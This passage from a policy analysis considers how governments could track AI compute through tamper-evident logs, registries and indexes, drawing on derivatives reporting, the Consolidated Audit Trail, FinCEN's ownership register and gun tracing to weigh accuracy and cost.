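To prove that C is unchanged without showing the regulator A, B or D, the firm sends C, the hash of D, and the combined hash of A and B. The regulator hashes C, joins the result to the hash of D and hashes the pair, then joins that to the combined hash of A and B and hashes again.

This proof needs two hashes besides the record. Each time the log doubles, the tree gains a layer and the proof gains one hash. A proof for a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) records needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, and one for a log of about a billion records needs 30 hashes.

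The firm should add a random number to each record before hashing it, so that an outsider can't guess the contents of a simple record and check the guess against its hash. When the firm adds new records, it has to prove that the new log still contains the old one unchanged. To fix a mistake, it adds a correction and leaves the original in place, which gives investigators an audit trail.

An inclusion proof shows that a record has not changed since the firm logged it. It can't show that the record was true, or that the firm logged everything. If a provider rents out 20 million chip-hours and logs 5 million, it can produce a valid proof for the false figure. A rental that it never logged has no hash, so the tree will look normal without it.

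The log is still useful because a firm that must send a root every day has to enter any false figure before it knows whether anyone will investigate, and it can't change the figure later to match the customer's bill or the chip seller's invoice.

The best-known logs of this kind protect websites. A browser checks that a website is genuine by looking at its certificate, which is issued by a certificate authority. An attacker with a false certificate can impersonate the site. Under Certificate Transparency, certificate authorities submit the certificates they issue to public logs that use hash trees. Chrome and some other browsers reject public certificates that lack evidence of logging, and website owners can search the logs for certificates they didn't request.

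Compute records would be harder to police than website certificates. Website owners can spot false certificates because the logs are public, whereas firms would keep their compute records confidential. Chrome also rejects certificates that are missing from the logs, but a chip works whether or not anyone logs its sale. Regulators could partly compensate by arranging for customers to receive a proof of their own entries, so that they could complain about errors, and for manufacturers to refuse warranty repairs on chips with no logged sale. These measures would do little if the buyer and seller colluded.

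### Slow answers and missed patterns

Officials can search a central registry in seconds without telling anyone. With an index, they have to ask the firm and wait for an answer, so the firm finds out which customer interests them. A cloud provider might be tempted to warn an important client.

The wait is probably the easier problem to solve. Many large gun makers, importers and wholesalers take part in NTC Connect, a voluntary programme that lets ATF search a firm's electronic sales records by serial number while the data stay with the firm. ATF is also working on FFL DIRECT, a service that would let firms answer trace requests automatically. Large cloud providers and chip sellers could do the same, and no employee would need to see the request. Governments could also forbid firms to warn customers, as American law forbids banks to tell customers about suspicious activity reports. Even a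 delay of 9.3 days, ATF's average, might be tolerable during a 60-day training run, though not if someone was about to move chips abroad.

Patterns across firms are harder to find when firms keep the records, because officials have to suspect something before they can send a query. ATF partly addresses this by requiring dealers to report some events without a query. They must report when they sell two or more handguns to the same buyer within five consecutive business days, and must report thefts and losses within 48 hours. But a trafficker who buys one handgun from each of five dealers does not trigger a multiple-sale report.

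An index in which all sellers use the same code for each buyer could do better. If a company bought 105,000 H100s from three sellers, officials would see three entries under one code and could ask each seller for the quantity. They would still have the separate problem of adding up what a customer rents from several clouds. If the index included all the quantities, officials wouldn't have to ask, but a thief who got hold of the codes could see how many chips each company had bought.

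As a compromise, the index could include quantities only for sales of more than, say, 1,000 chips. A buyer could split its orders into lots of 900 to stay below the limit, but it would need more than 100 orders to reach 105,000 chips. That many entries under one code would give officials good grounds to ask for the records.

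## Does a copied record stay reliable? Evidence from derivatives reporting

A registry, a monthly report and an index all require firms to copy information from their own files. The copy can be wrong from the start or go out of date. No government has run a registry of AI chips long enough to show how often this happens. But financial regulators have made firms copy records of derivatives into separate databases for more than a decade, and they have published some of the results.

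Many of these derivatives are swaps, private contracts in which two parties exchange payments that depend on something such as an interest rate. Many people blamed the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 on weak regulation of such contracts. In 2010 the US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which made firms report every swap to a "swap data repository", a new kind of company that stores the data and gives regulators access. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) writes the reporting rules.

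The same law requires most swaps to go through a clearing house, a company that steps between the two parties and takes on the risk that either fails to pay. A clearing house must know who owes what to do this, so it has detailed primary records of every swap it clears. Congress still wanted a second set in the repositories. A cloud provider that had to copy its customer accounts into a central registry would be in much the same position as a clearing house.

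### How one swap becomes three contracts

Suppose a bank and a fund, both members of a clearing house, agree to a swap on $100 million. The trading platform or one of the parties reports the contract to a repository under an identifier, say 001. When the clearing house accepts the swap, it ends contract 001 and replaces it with two contracts on equal and opposite terms. Contract 002 is between the bank and the clearing house, and contract 003 is between the fund and the clearing house. Traders call the three contracts alpha, beta and gamma.

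The clearing house then reports 002 and 003. If it uses a different repository from the one that holds 001, the audit trail depends on somebody telling the original repository that the contract has ended, and on somebody recording that 002 and 003 replaced it.

If the message that 001 has ended goes missing, that repository still shows an open contract between the bank and the fund. An official who adds up both databases will count $300 million of open contracts instead of $200 million, and the bank's position will look twice as large as it is. If the link goes missing, the official sees two contracts with the clearing house but can't tell that the bank and the fund traded with each other. Only the report on 001 contains the original parties, the trading platform and the time of the deal, which officials need when investigating suspicious trading.

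These problems occurred in practice. According to the CFTC's *Amendments to Swap Data Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements for Cleared Swaps* (2016), the agency had based its first reporting rules, adopted in December 2011, largely on uncleared swaps, which remain a single contract. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), an industry group, complained that cleared swaps not marked as ended were harming data quality. CME, a large American exchange group with its own clearing house, said traders rarely gave it the details it needed to report the end of the original contract. The Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC), which ran a competing repository, said some clearing houses failed to report these endings in the format it required.

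### How copying errors add up

Even a low error rate can leave errors in many records, because each record has many fields. Suppose a record has 20 fields and a firm copies each one correctly 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole record is correct is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. If someone then copies the record into another database with the same accuracy, the chance falls to 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%.

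| Accuracy for each field | Records intact after one copy | Records intact after two copies |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 13% |
| 99% | 82% | 67% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 96% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99.6% |

To keep 99% of records intact when they are copied once, a firm could make only about one mistake in every 2,000 fields.

In practice, errors are not independent. Typing errors are rare when software fills in the records, but if a firm has set it up to put the wrong date in a field, that field will be wrong in every record. Some firms' reports will then be useless while others' are nearly perfect. This kind of error is easier to repair, because one correction fixes all the firm's future reports. The calculation also counts a misspelt contact name the same as a wrong quantity of chips, so a regulator should care more about the accuracy of a few important fields than about the share of perfect records.

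### CME, DTCC and the choice of repository

Two lawsuits arose over which repository should receive a clearing house's reports. CME sued the CFTC on 8 November 2012, five days before its clearing house had to comply with the reporting rules. In its complaint, quoted in Treasury & Risk's *CME Group Sues CFTC to Block Swap Rules* (2012), CME called the rules "costly, cumbersome, and duplicative". CME objected that the CFTC could already get the data directly. According to FindKnowDo's *CME Sues CFTC Over Reporting Rules for Cleared Swaps (with Lofchie Comment)*, it also claimed that the CFTC had no authority to issue the rule and had not weighed its costs and benefits.

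At this stage, CME was in effect arguing that records should stay with the firm that made them. It also had a commercial reason to sue. The CFTC had provisionally registered repositories run by DTCC and Intercontinental Exchange (ICE) but had not yet answered CME's June application, according to Treasury & Risk's *DTCC Faults CME's Suit Against CFTC* (2012). Without its own repository, CME would have had to hand its data to another company. DTCC asked to join the case on the CFTC's side, according to Finextra's *DTCC files to support CFTC in CME swaps lawsuit* (2012).

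The day after it sued, CME also asked the CFTC to approve Rule 1001, a new CME rule under which data on all swaps that CME cleared would go to CME's repository. CFTC staff had recently issued guidance indicating that clearing houses could not require data to go to their own repositories, according to a ruling in the later case, *DTCC Data Repository (U.S.) LLC et al v. United States Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (Jackson, 2014). Staff withdrew the guidance on 28 November, six weeks after issuing it. On the same day, the CFTC (2012) asked for public comments on Rule 1001.

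CME dropped its suit a day later, according to Law360's *Chicago Mercantile Exchange Inc. v. United States Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2012). The Center for Financial Stability's *CME Withdraws (without Prejudice) Suit Against CFTC as to Swap Data Repository* (2012) presumes the two events were connected, which seems likely given the dates. CME withdrew the case without prejudice, so it could have sued again.

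The CFTC (2013) approved Rule 1001 on 6 March 2013. Although the rule grew out of a complaint about duplication, the approved text also lets either party to a cleared swap ask CME to send the same data to a second repository.

DTCC sued the CFTC in May 2013. DTCC said that its repository was the only one without a link to a clearing house, and that CME was using its position in clearing to win customers for a separate service. It also argued that the arrangement would raise costs and cause "duplication and fragmentation" of swap data, which could put the whole market at risk. In March 2014 Judge Jackson dismissed DTCC's claims about the withdrawn guidance and a similar ICE rule, because neither involved a final CFTC decision that a court could review. She let both claims against the approval of CME's rule continue.

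Both sides then asked for judgment without a trial. In its August 2014 brief, the CFTC argued that its regulations gave nobody a right to choose the repository (summarised in Powell 2014). The agency had deliberately not created one, because a repository largely owned by swap dealers, like DTCC's, might then dominate the market. It added that DTCC already received most of the data on cleared swaps, and that the agency didn't mind which registered repository got the data as long as one did.

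CME and DTCC were both partly right about reliability. CME (2013) told the CFTC that its repository would receive data that its clearing house already maintained, so one company would be responsible for both the primary record and the copy. If the original swap had been reported to DTCC, though, that swap and the two cleared swaps that replaced it would be split between two databases. DTCC's repository could have held all three, but then every change at the clearing house would have had to be sent to another company's system.

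Competition is a weaker argument than it seems. NERA Economic Consulting's *CME Proposed Rule 1001* notes that, even without such a rule, the CFTC had recognised the market might end up with only a few repositories, or even one. The CFTC originally assumed that up to 15 would register, but in a later notice it counted four. NERA also doubted that CME would pass its savings on to customers. With only a few repositories, customers had little choice anyway, and officials still had to recombine the data.

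### How the 2016 rule repaired the trail

The CFTC's June 2016 rule lets whoever first reports a swap choose the repository. The trading platform or one of the parties usually reports the original swap, and the clearing house reports the two contracts that replace it. So CME, as a clearing house, could keep using its own repository, and the CFTC accepted that the records of one cleared trade would sometimes be split between two databases.

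To connect them, the clearing house must tell the first repository that the original swap has ended. Its report must include the identifiers of the original swap and both replacements, and the name of the repository that holds the replacements. The reports on the replacements must also identify the original, so an official can start from any of the three swaps and find the other two.

ISDA, DTCC and the data company Markit considered the extra links redundant. They would be if every report were correct, but a second link is useful when the first contains a mistake. Its value is limited because both links come from the clearing house. If a trader gives the clearing house the wrong identifier for the original swap, both links will be wrong in the same way.

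Eurex and LCH, two of Europe's largest clearing houses, objected that the new reporting duty would force them to connect to every registered repository and follow each one's technical requirements. Eurex suggested dropping these reports because a swap, by definition, ceases to exist once a clearing house accepts it. This is logically correct, but someone looking only at the first repository couldn't tell whether a clearing house had accepted the swap.

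CME proposed instead that the clearing house report all three contracts. This seems the neatest solution, since one firm would have been responsible for the whole trail. The CFTC rejected it because the clearing house learns about a swap later than the trading platform does, and would have to collect details it doesn't need for clearing. Any delay in clearing would also delay the report. The agency chose speed and existing practice over a single source, and relied on identifiers to reconnect the data.

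The rule did remove some duplicate reporting by no longer requiring swap dealers to report daily values for cleared swaps when the clearing house already reported them. Markit thought the dealers' figures might also be useful, while Eurex replied that the clearing house's valuation method was the industry standard. Little changed in practice, because CFTC staff had excused dealers from this requirement since reporting began.

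The CFTC thought it could overcome the remaining fragmentation if every repository gave it accurate data on individual swaps. That condition is demanding because a wrong identifier does more damage when records are split across repositories than in a single database, where an official might still find both records by comparing dates and amounts.

### What happens when both parties report

American rules make one party responsible for reporting a swap, although the other must give notice of any error it discovers. In the European Union, the European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR) usually requires both parties to report the trade separately to a trade repository, the European term for a swap data repository. For each report, the repositories look for the other party's report (pairing) and then compare the contents of the two (matching).

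Only 40% of swap trades were properly matched, according to *Data reveals Emir swaps report matching rates at 40%*. This was the first official rate disclosed after EMIR reporting began in 2014, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets regulator, released it only after a freedom of information request.

A matching rate of 40% is possible even when most of the information is right. In the example with 20 fields, a pair of reports matches only if both parties get all 20 right, which is the same calculation as two copies in a row. Accuracy of 97.7% per field would produce a matching rate of 40%. Missing reports also lower the rate, so it can't be converted into an actual error rate per field.

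The EU introduced stricter reporting standards in April 2024. At first, repositories rejected about 20% of submissions for wrong or missing data in individual fields, and trade-level discrepancies were 33.91%, according to A-Team Insight. Rejections fell to between 1% and 2.5% within about a year. That is a good sign, but automatic checks mostly catch blank fields and impossible values. They won't catch a report that gives $100 million for a $10 million contract.

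ESMA's *2025 Report on quality and use of data* (2026) has the latest figures on whether the two sides' reports agree:

| EMIR reports that ESMA flagged | Mid-2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrepancies in outstanding trades | about 30% | 10–12% |
| Discrepancies in outstanding positions | about 55% | 10–12% |
| Reports with no partner | about 30% | 10–12% |

These figures can't be compared with the old matching rate to measure progress since 2014, because two reports can be paired and still differ. They do show a large improvement over 18 months. Even so, the database held about 35 million open records a day in 2025, so 10–12% is roughly 3.5 to 4.2 million records.

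Many mismatches start with the identifier. Finberg (2025) notes that even before the new standards, ESMA had stressed that both parties must use the same identifier and report matching data. If they use different identifiers, a repository may treat a single trade as two. Other mismatches come from ordinary details. In separate reports on trades in shares and other instruments, ESMA's *2025 Report on Quality and Use of Data webinar* (2026) mainly found inconsistent times, quantities and trading venue codes. In reports on securities lending and similar deals, the two sides' descriptions of the loan and the collateral still often failed to match.

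Information that changes during the contract seems harder to keep correct than information that firms enter once. By the end of 2025, about 10% of EMIR records had no valuation, down from a peak of more than 25% earlier in the year. Only about 2% had a blank or abnormal end date, and about 0.6% had a problem with the field that names the party responsible for reporting. A firm can take the end date from the contract, but it has to keep sending new valuations.

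ESMA gives several reasons for the improvement. All repositories now use the same file format, and there is a global identifier for types of derivative that lack another standard code. ESMA also asked 18 national regulators to contact 86 reporting firms about 228 problems. A year later, 149 of these problems (65%) had improved significantly, which means only that the number of misreported derivatives had fallen by at least half.

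ESMA credits much of this progress to regulators' follow-up. This probably helped, but there was no comparison group, and firms would have become better at using the new standards anyway. Fines are unlikely to explain much, since national regulators took only two enforcement measures over EMIR reporting in 2024, one of them a €90,000 fine.

### Do two reports make the data more reliable?

Low matching rates are partly evidence that two-sided reporting works, because a mismatch reveals an error that a single report would have hidden. Suppose the parties to 1,000 trades each report 20 fields with 99% accuracy. If only one party reports, about 182 of the records will contain an error, and all 182 will look normal. If both report, the results are as follows:

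| Result | Trades |
|---|---|
| Both reports correct, so they match | 669 |
| One report correct and one wrong | 298 |
| Both reports wrong | 33 |

Almost all of the last two groups will fail to match, because two parties rarely make the same random mistake. The data therefore look much worse, but the regulator has 331 cases to investigate instead of 182 errors that it doesn't know about.

But a mismatch doesn't show which party is wrong. ESMA says it can't assign some discrepancies to one side in advance, so regulators may have to contact both, sometimes in different countries. The obvious way to settle it is to check the contract or invoice. Two-sided reporting therefore makes it more important that firms keep good primary records and that the regulator can see them.

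A second report is also a much less useful check if it comes from the same source as the first. EU firms may delegate their reporting, although they stay legally responsible for it. If a fund lets its bank report for both of them, the two reports will probably agree because the bank's system produced both. An error in that system will appear in both reports, so it won't lower the matching rate.

Imperfect copies can still be useful. European regulators checked EMIR data almost daily during the energy crisis of 2022 and 2023, and used it to look for exposure to struggling American banks in 2023. But ESMA's report also describes poor data quality as a significant impediment to the European Central Bank's work on derivatives. Officials can spot a large build-up of risk from data with many small errors, but they risk accusing a firm wrongly if they rely on a single record.

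Regulators can sometimes avoid requiring a second report by calculating what they need from the first. ESMA used to collect separate summary data on share trading, but has now started to calculate the results from reports on individual transactions. For several measures, including the smallest step by which a share's price may move, more than 90% of shares got the same value from either source. The results for large trades in non-European shares differed more. ESMA also had to remove duplicate transactions centrally before adding up the rest.

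### Applying the evidence to compute leases

A lease of computing power can change many times. The customer may add chips, move to a newer model, sublet part of the capacity or leave early. After each change, somebody has to mark the old record as ended and link it to the new one, which is the problem the CFTC had with cleared swaps.

Suppose a developer rents 4,000 H100s and then replaces the contract with one for 4,500. If nobody reports the end of the first lease, the registry will show 8,500 chips. At 40% utilisation, 4,500 H100s would perform about 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 60 days, just under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The same calculation with 8,500 chips gives 1.7 × 10²⁵, so officials might question the developer about a training run that its chips could not have completed in that time. Conversely, a missing report of extra chips could hide a run that crossed the threshold.

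Compute also has no clearing house. When a swap is cleared, the clearing house, a regulated company, is a party to both contracts that replace the original swap, and could lose a lot of money if its records were wrong. The closest equivalent is a cloud provider, which is a party to all its own leases and bills from the same records. The provider should report changes and assign each lease its identifier. Similarly, under the CFTC's rule, the firm that first reports a swap usually creates its identifier.

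A reseller is in the middle of a chain, as a clearing house is, but it has less reason to keep complete records of how the transactions are linked. If it rents 4,000 chips from a cloud provider and sublets 2,500 to one company and 1,500 to another, its accounts should balance. But reports on the two subleases would need to include the identifier of the main lease, or officials might count the same chips twice. Since resellers may leave chips idle, the numbers of chips rented and sublet won't always match, even when every report is correct.

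Reports from both sides of a lease could reveal unreported changes, but only if both sides report the same things. The parties to a swap sign the same terms, but a provider may report chip-hours while a developer reports FLOP, and both figures can be right without matching. A regulator should match the lease identifier, chip model, quantity and dates, and treat any comparison of FLOP as a separate check with a wide margin.

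Compute records should be much easier to manage than financial ones because there would be far fewer of them. If a country had 1,000 large compute leases and 12% of the reports had no matching report from the other party, staff would have 120 cases to look into, compared with millions in the EU's derivatives data. They could ask for the contract and the latest bill in every case. The European figures are therefore a better guide to how bad the first reports might be than to how long the errors would last. An index could reduce this work further, because firms would copy fewer fields and officials could check the contracts against a tamper-evident log.

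None of this helps when a company trains a model in its own data centre, because no second party could contradict a wrong figure.

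## What duplicate reporting costs, and whether it is worth paying

Building and running a reporting system costs money before officials can use it to find errors or catch violators. Some of that expense comes with any reporting duty. The rest comes only from sending the same information to several places or from the government keeping a second copy.

### Where the money goes

A firm first has to pay for a secure connection to each body that receives its data, and it has to test that connection again whenever the rules change. It also has to convert its records to fit the official form, for example by turning a stock code into a chip model and a TPP figure. When the recipient rejects a report, an employee has to find the mistake and send a new version. The recipient pays to run the database and needs staff who understand the reports.

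The number of reporting links grows quickly if every firm reports separately to every body. With 20 firms and three bodies, there are 20 × 3 = 60 links. If the firms send their reports to one shared hub, which passes them on, there are 20 + 3 = 23.

| Bodies receiving reports from 20 firms | Separate links | Links through a hub |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 21 |
| 2 | 40 | 22 |
| 3 | 60 | 23 |
| 5 | 100 | 25 |

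A hub is pointless for a single recipient, but with three recipients it saves 37 links. If each link cost $100,000 a year to maintain, that hub would save money as long as it cost less than $3.7 million a year to run.

The hub also reduces the number of reports firms have to correct. If the 20 firms report monthly, they send 720 reports a year to three bodies but 240 to a hub. European derivatives reporting had a 20% rejection rate when new standards began in 2024. At that rate, the firms would have to fix 144 reports a year without the hub and 48 with it. At 2%, they would have to fix about 14 and 5, so the hub prevents fewer corrections as firms get used to the system.

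Mapping is harder to reduce, because any reduction depends on the bodies wanting the same information, and BIS, the European Commission and New York currently ask for different things. A company covered by all three would still have to prepare three different filings, even if a hub let it send them all to one place.

### Official estimates for compute rules

American agencies have to estimate how much paperwork their rules create. BIS estimated that the quarterly reports on training runs and clusters it proposed in September 2024 would take all companies together 5,000 hours a year. If 15 companies had to report, that would be about 333 hours each, or two months of one person's time. At $150 an hour, the total would be $750,000 a year, which is very little for companies whose individual chip orders can cost tens of millions. But the estimate doesn't include what companies would lose if somebody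 leaked their training plans.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the costs of bills for Congress, has examined two bills on chips and cloud access. CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) covers the version that a House committee approved in March 2026, which might require exporters to use on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers. CBO expects BIS to need ten more staff at $240,000 each a year, for a total of $12 million up to 2031. Firms that make, sell or transfer advanced chips but don't need a licence would have to give BIS information on request. CBO thinks they would have this information readily available, and that complying would cost them less than $214 million a year, the level at which federal law treats a duty on private firms as expensive.

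This mildly supports relying on records that firms already keep. However, CBO did not count the cost of trackers or audits for exports that need a licence, because the law on such estimates does not treat licence conditions as mandates. The estimate of firms' costs may therefore omit the most expensive part of the bill.

CBO's *H.R. 2683, Remote Access Security Act* reaches a very different result for the bill to extend export controls to cloud services. The government's costs are similar, at seven staff and $9 million up to 2030, but CBO expects the cost to firms to exceed the threshold, which was then $206 million. The cost to firms includes both compliance and the revenue they would lose from foreign customers they could no longer serve. CBO does not separate the two, so we can't tell from its estimate what reporting alone would cost cloud providers.

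Under the November 2026 rule, the monthly report probably takes little work, because it is similar to an invoice. The customer checks that support it will take more. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters all to investigate their customers. According to the National Law Review, exporters that ship without a licence must also tell the recipient that a later change of use could require one.

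These checks make firms duplicate each other's work, even where nothing goes to the government. A data centre that buys from five suppliers has to give all five evidence about the same customers, and each supplier keeps its own file. Twenty such data centres would need 100 exchanges of evidence. A shared auditor could reduce the number to 25, by the same calculation as for the hub, but only if BIS let suppliers rely on the auditor's findings.

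### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The United States already has a very large central database in addition to firms' own records. This database, the Consolidated Audit Trail, tracks orders for American shares and options from when a broker receives them until they are carried out or cancelled. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates these markets, used to rely heavily on asking brokers for their records. It sent them questionnaires known as "blue sheets" and introduced an electronic version in the late 1980s.

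The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains that this was not enough because trading had become fast and spread over many exchanges, and combining data from different sources was slow and error-prone. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, to create a single database. They told the SEC that it was fully working in July 2024.

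It has cost much more than the SEC expected:

| | Annual cost of the central system |
|---|---|
| SEC estimate, 2016 | $55.8 million |
| 2025 budget, as first approved | over $248 million |
| 2025 forecast after cuts | about $196 million |
| 2026 budget | about $156 million |

InvestmentNews' *SEC moves to cut costs for Consolidated Audit Trail after court setback* gives the reduced 2025 forecast. All four figures cover only the central system, and brokers pay separately for their own reporting.

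Most of the overrun seems to come from the amount of data. The 2016 plan expected about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system took in 154 trillion events in 2024. The original estimate works out at $3.8 million per trillion records, while the 2025 budget comes to about $1.6 million per trillion at the 2024 volume. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that each record cost less to handle than planned and that there were ten times as many. According to the CAT NMS Plan (2026), the exchanges' joint body for the audit trail, the vast majority of the money goes to cloud hosting and the company that operates the database.

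A compute registry could avoid this problem or repeat it, depending on how much detail it collects. One monthly report on each of 1,000 large leases would produce 12,000 records a year, which would fit in a spreadsheet. Readings from individual chips add up much faster. For 10 million chips:

| Frequency of readings | Records a year |
|---|---|
| Monthly | 120 million |
| Hourly | 88 billion |
| Every second | 315 trillion |

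A registry that collected every chip's activity each second would receive twice as many records as the audit trail did in 2024. Providers would do better to keep the detailed meter readings themselves and send the registry only totals.

Deciding who should pay for the audit trail has caused almost as much trouble as its cost. Under a funding order that the SEC approved in 2023, the exchanges and other self-regulatory bodies were responsible for about a third of the costs and brokers for the rest, according to *Cat on life support after appeals court ruling*, a Risk.net article. The exchanges could also pass their share on to brokers. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the order, finding that the SEC had not properly justified letting the exchanges pass on all their costs and had relied on its 2016 economic analysis although costs had since changed a great deal. The ruling left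 the database in place, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025).

In March 2026, the SEC approved a new fee model for the stock trade audit trail, with fees based on the number of shares traded, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Approves New Fee Model for Stock Trade Audit Trail* (2026). Eight days later, opponents challenged the funding in court again. A compute registry funded by fees on chip sellers or cloud providers would probably face a similar fight, especially if the first cost estimate is wrong.

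The SEC also gave up collecting much of the personal data it had wanted. In 2020 it let the exchanges leave out social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025 it did the same for the names, addresses and birth years of Americans. In January 2026 it let them delete the personal data they had already collected, and stop collecting the names of companies and foreigners.

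The remaining system is fairly close to the index design. Officials can use a code in the database to follow one customer's trades across brokers, but they have to ask a broker who the customer is. This protects privacy, and officials can still search for suspicious patterns before they ask for a name. The drawback is that the SEC can't switch off the electronic blue sheets, which the audit trail had once seemed likely to make less important. FINRA did retire another older system in 2021, after checking that the new data were accurate and reliable enough.

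The future of the audit trail is uncertain, although nobody in charge of it is proposing to abolish it. Atkins (2026), in *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*, told the exchanges in August that he had asked staff to draft a repeal of the 2012 rule. Exchanges and brokers would then use the existing system to report to the SEC or a body it chose. He did not expect the transition to finish before late 2027. *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, from the brokers' lobby SIFMA, asks for much the same and calls on the SEC to pay for the system from its own budget. An agency would have more reason to ask whether it needs the data if it had to pay for them itself.

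### Reporting the same trade under three European laws

The audit trail's budgets show what it costs to run a database, but a European review gives a better idea of what firms spend on reporting. Three EU laws require overlapping reports: EMIR for derivatives, MiFIR for trades in shares, bonds and some derivatives, and SFTR for securities lending and similar deals. Firms often have to report the same derivative under both EMIR and MiFIR, in different formats and through different channels.

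ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026) identifies three main causes of firms' reporting costs: the laws change often and at different times, firms report the same trades more than once, and both parties to a trade have to report it and then reconcile their versions. ESMA concludes that these causes matter more than the volume of data. This finding differs from the American experience because ESMA looked at firms' costs, and a firm needs a second set of software for a second format whether it reports ten trades or a million.

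The consultancy Deloitte surveyed a fairly small number of firms for the review. ESMA then used three methods to estimate the costs for the whole market, and compared them with a system in which firms report each trade once for all three laws:

| | Method 1 | Method 2 | Method 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current cost a year | €1.62 billion | €1.04 billion | €4.18 billion |
| One-off cost of changing | €1.54 billion | €0.91 billion | €3.65 billion |
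| Cost a year if firms report once | €1.27 billion | €0.79 billion | €3.17 billion |
| Saving | 22% | 24% | 24% |

The three methods give similar percentages, but this is weak evidence that the percentages are right, because all three start from the same survey. Firms in that sample would save just over €1 million a year in total. ESMA scaled this up to between €253 million and €1 billion. It presents the results as an order of magnitude, and we should treat them as no more precise than that.

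Merging the reports would save a lot of money, but more than three-quarters of the cost would remain, because firms would still have to report their trades. Governments that want cheap compute reporting should therefore consider both how much information they ask for and how many times they ask for it.

The savings would also be uneven. Investment firms would recover their costs in the first year, and banks and dealers after the third. Companies outside finance would recover only about 30% of theirs in ten years, although ESMA treats this figure with caution because many of these companies couldn't separate the cost of these reports from their other costs. Some market infrastructure firms would end up paying more. A compute reform could have a similar effect on small cloud companies, which would have to pay for new software but would save little because they file few reports.

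The 18 national authorities and EU bodies in the review estimate their combined cost at about €19 million a year, so firms spend at least 50 times as much as regulators. Most of the cost of a reporting rule is therefore not in the budget of the agency that writes it. The authorities expect a single system to save them 9–11%, after significant one-off costs.

ESMA considered three smaller reforms as a first step. It preferred the one that keeps the current reporting formats but makes one party report for both. Another would take derivatives traded on EU exchanges out of EMIR, which might leave gaps in the data, and the third would need expensive changes to the formats. Under the preferred option, regulators would lose the second report, which now exposes errors in the first. The survey did not measure this loss.

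ESMA has not decided where the data should go. They could stay with national authorities, as they do now under MiFIR, go through those authorities to a central EU store, or go straight to an EU hub. Authorities worried about delays, cyber-attacks and losing access to the raw data if a hub took over.

"Report once" is still only a recommendation. According to ESMA (2026), it will need changes to EU law and a phased introduction. Linklaters' *ESMA’s final report proposes annual net cost savings* gives the second half of 2031 as a possible start. EMIR reporting began in 2014, so it may take 17 years to merge systems that lawmakers created separately. Agreeing on common formats for compute reports would be much easier now, while few firms have to file them.

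### A second register of company owners

American banks have had to identify the beneficial owners of their company customers since 2018. Congress decided this was not enough, and in the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 it ordered the Treasury's FinCEN to build a central register of company owners. Companies had to start reporting in January 2024.

There was a good case for the second collection. A bank's file is useful to investigators only if they know which bank to ask, and a shell company without an American bank account has no such file. A central register would let investigators search for an owner's name across all companies. Congress also told FinCEN to revise its rules for banks once the register existed, to remove unnecessary duplication.

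But the duty fell on millions of small businesses. FinCEN estimated that about 32.6 million companies would have to report, at a cost of roughly $22 billion in the first year, or about $675 each. Many of them had already given their bank the same names and birth dates. Large companies with offices, staff and tax returns in the United States were mostly exempt.

In March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States from the register, so only foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report. FinCEN had not yet revised the banks' rules, so companies had faced the cost of both collections without the promised relief. The register had operated for less than 15 months, and court orders had repeatedly suspended the filing deadline. This shows that a second collection can become politically impossible to defend, but we can't tell from it how many criminals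 a complete register would have caught.

Compute reporting would be easier to defend on cost. If 1,000 firms had to report and each spent $50,000 a year, the total would be $50 million, less than 0.25% of FinCEN's first-year cost estimate. These firms would also be much larger than the average small business.

The retreat does create a practical problem for a compute registry, because a full register of American company owners would have helped officials spot a smuggler buying through many shell companies. Without that register, chip sellers or the compute registry will have to collect the same information again, or officials will have to get it from the buyers' banks.

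### Is compute still worth measuring?

Some critics object to any compute reporting, however small the burden, because they think the amount of computation used to train a model is a poor and worsening guide to how dangerous it is. Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changing too quickly for fixed thresholds to work.

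Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the computation language models needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. If it keeps halving every eight months, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today could be matched with 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP in two years and 1.6 × 10²³ in four. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would then miss models as capable as the ones it was meant to catch.

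The Chinese company DeepSeek provided an example. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word) and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, this took:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek trained V3 with a third of the compute set as the EU's threshold and about 3% of the American one. A month after releasing V3, DeepSeek released R1, a model built from it. According to DeepSeek's own results, R1 did about as well as a leading OpenAI model on mathematics and programming tests.

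Developers can also improve a model after the main training run, or get better answers by running it for longer. In 2025 Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI had probably used less computation to train GPT-5 than its predecessor GPT-4.5, because it had put more effort into later stages of training. Users can add computation too. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so a user who made 10,000 attempts at a problem with a model like V3, each a million tokens long, would need about 7.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than 0.01% of the EU's threshold. Even at 10% of their peak speed, 32 H100s could do the work in under three days.

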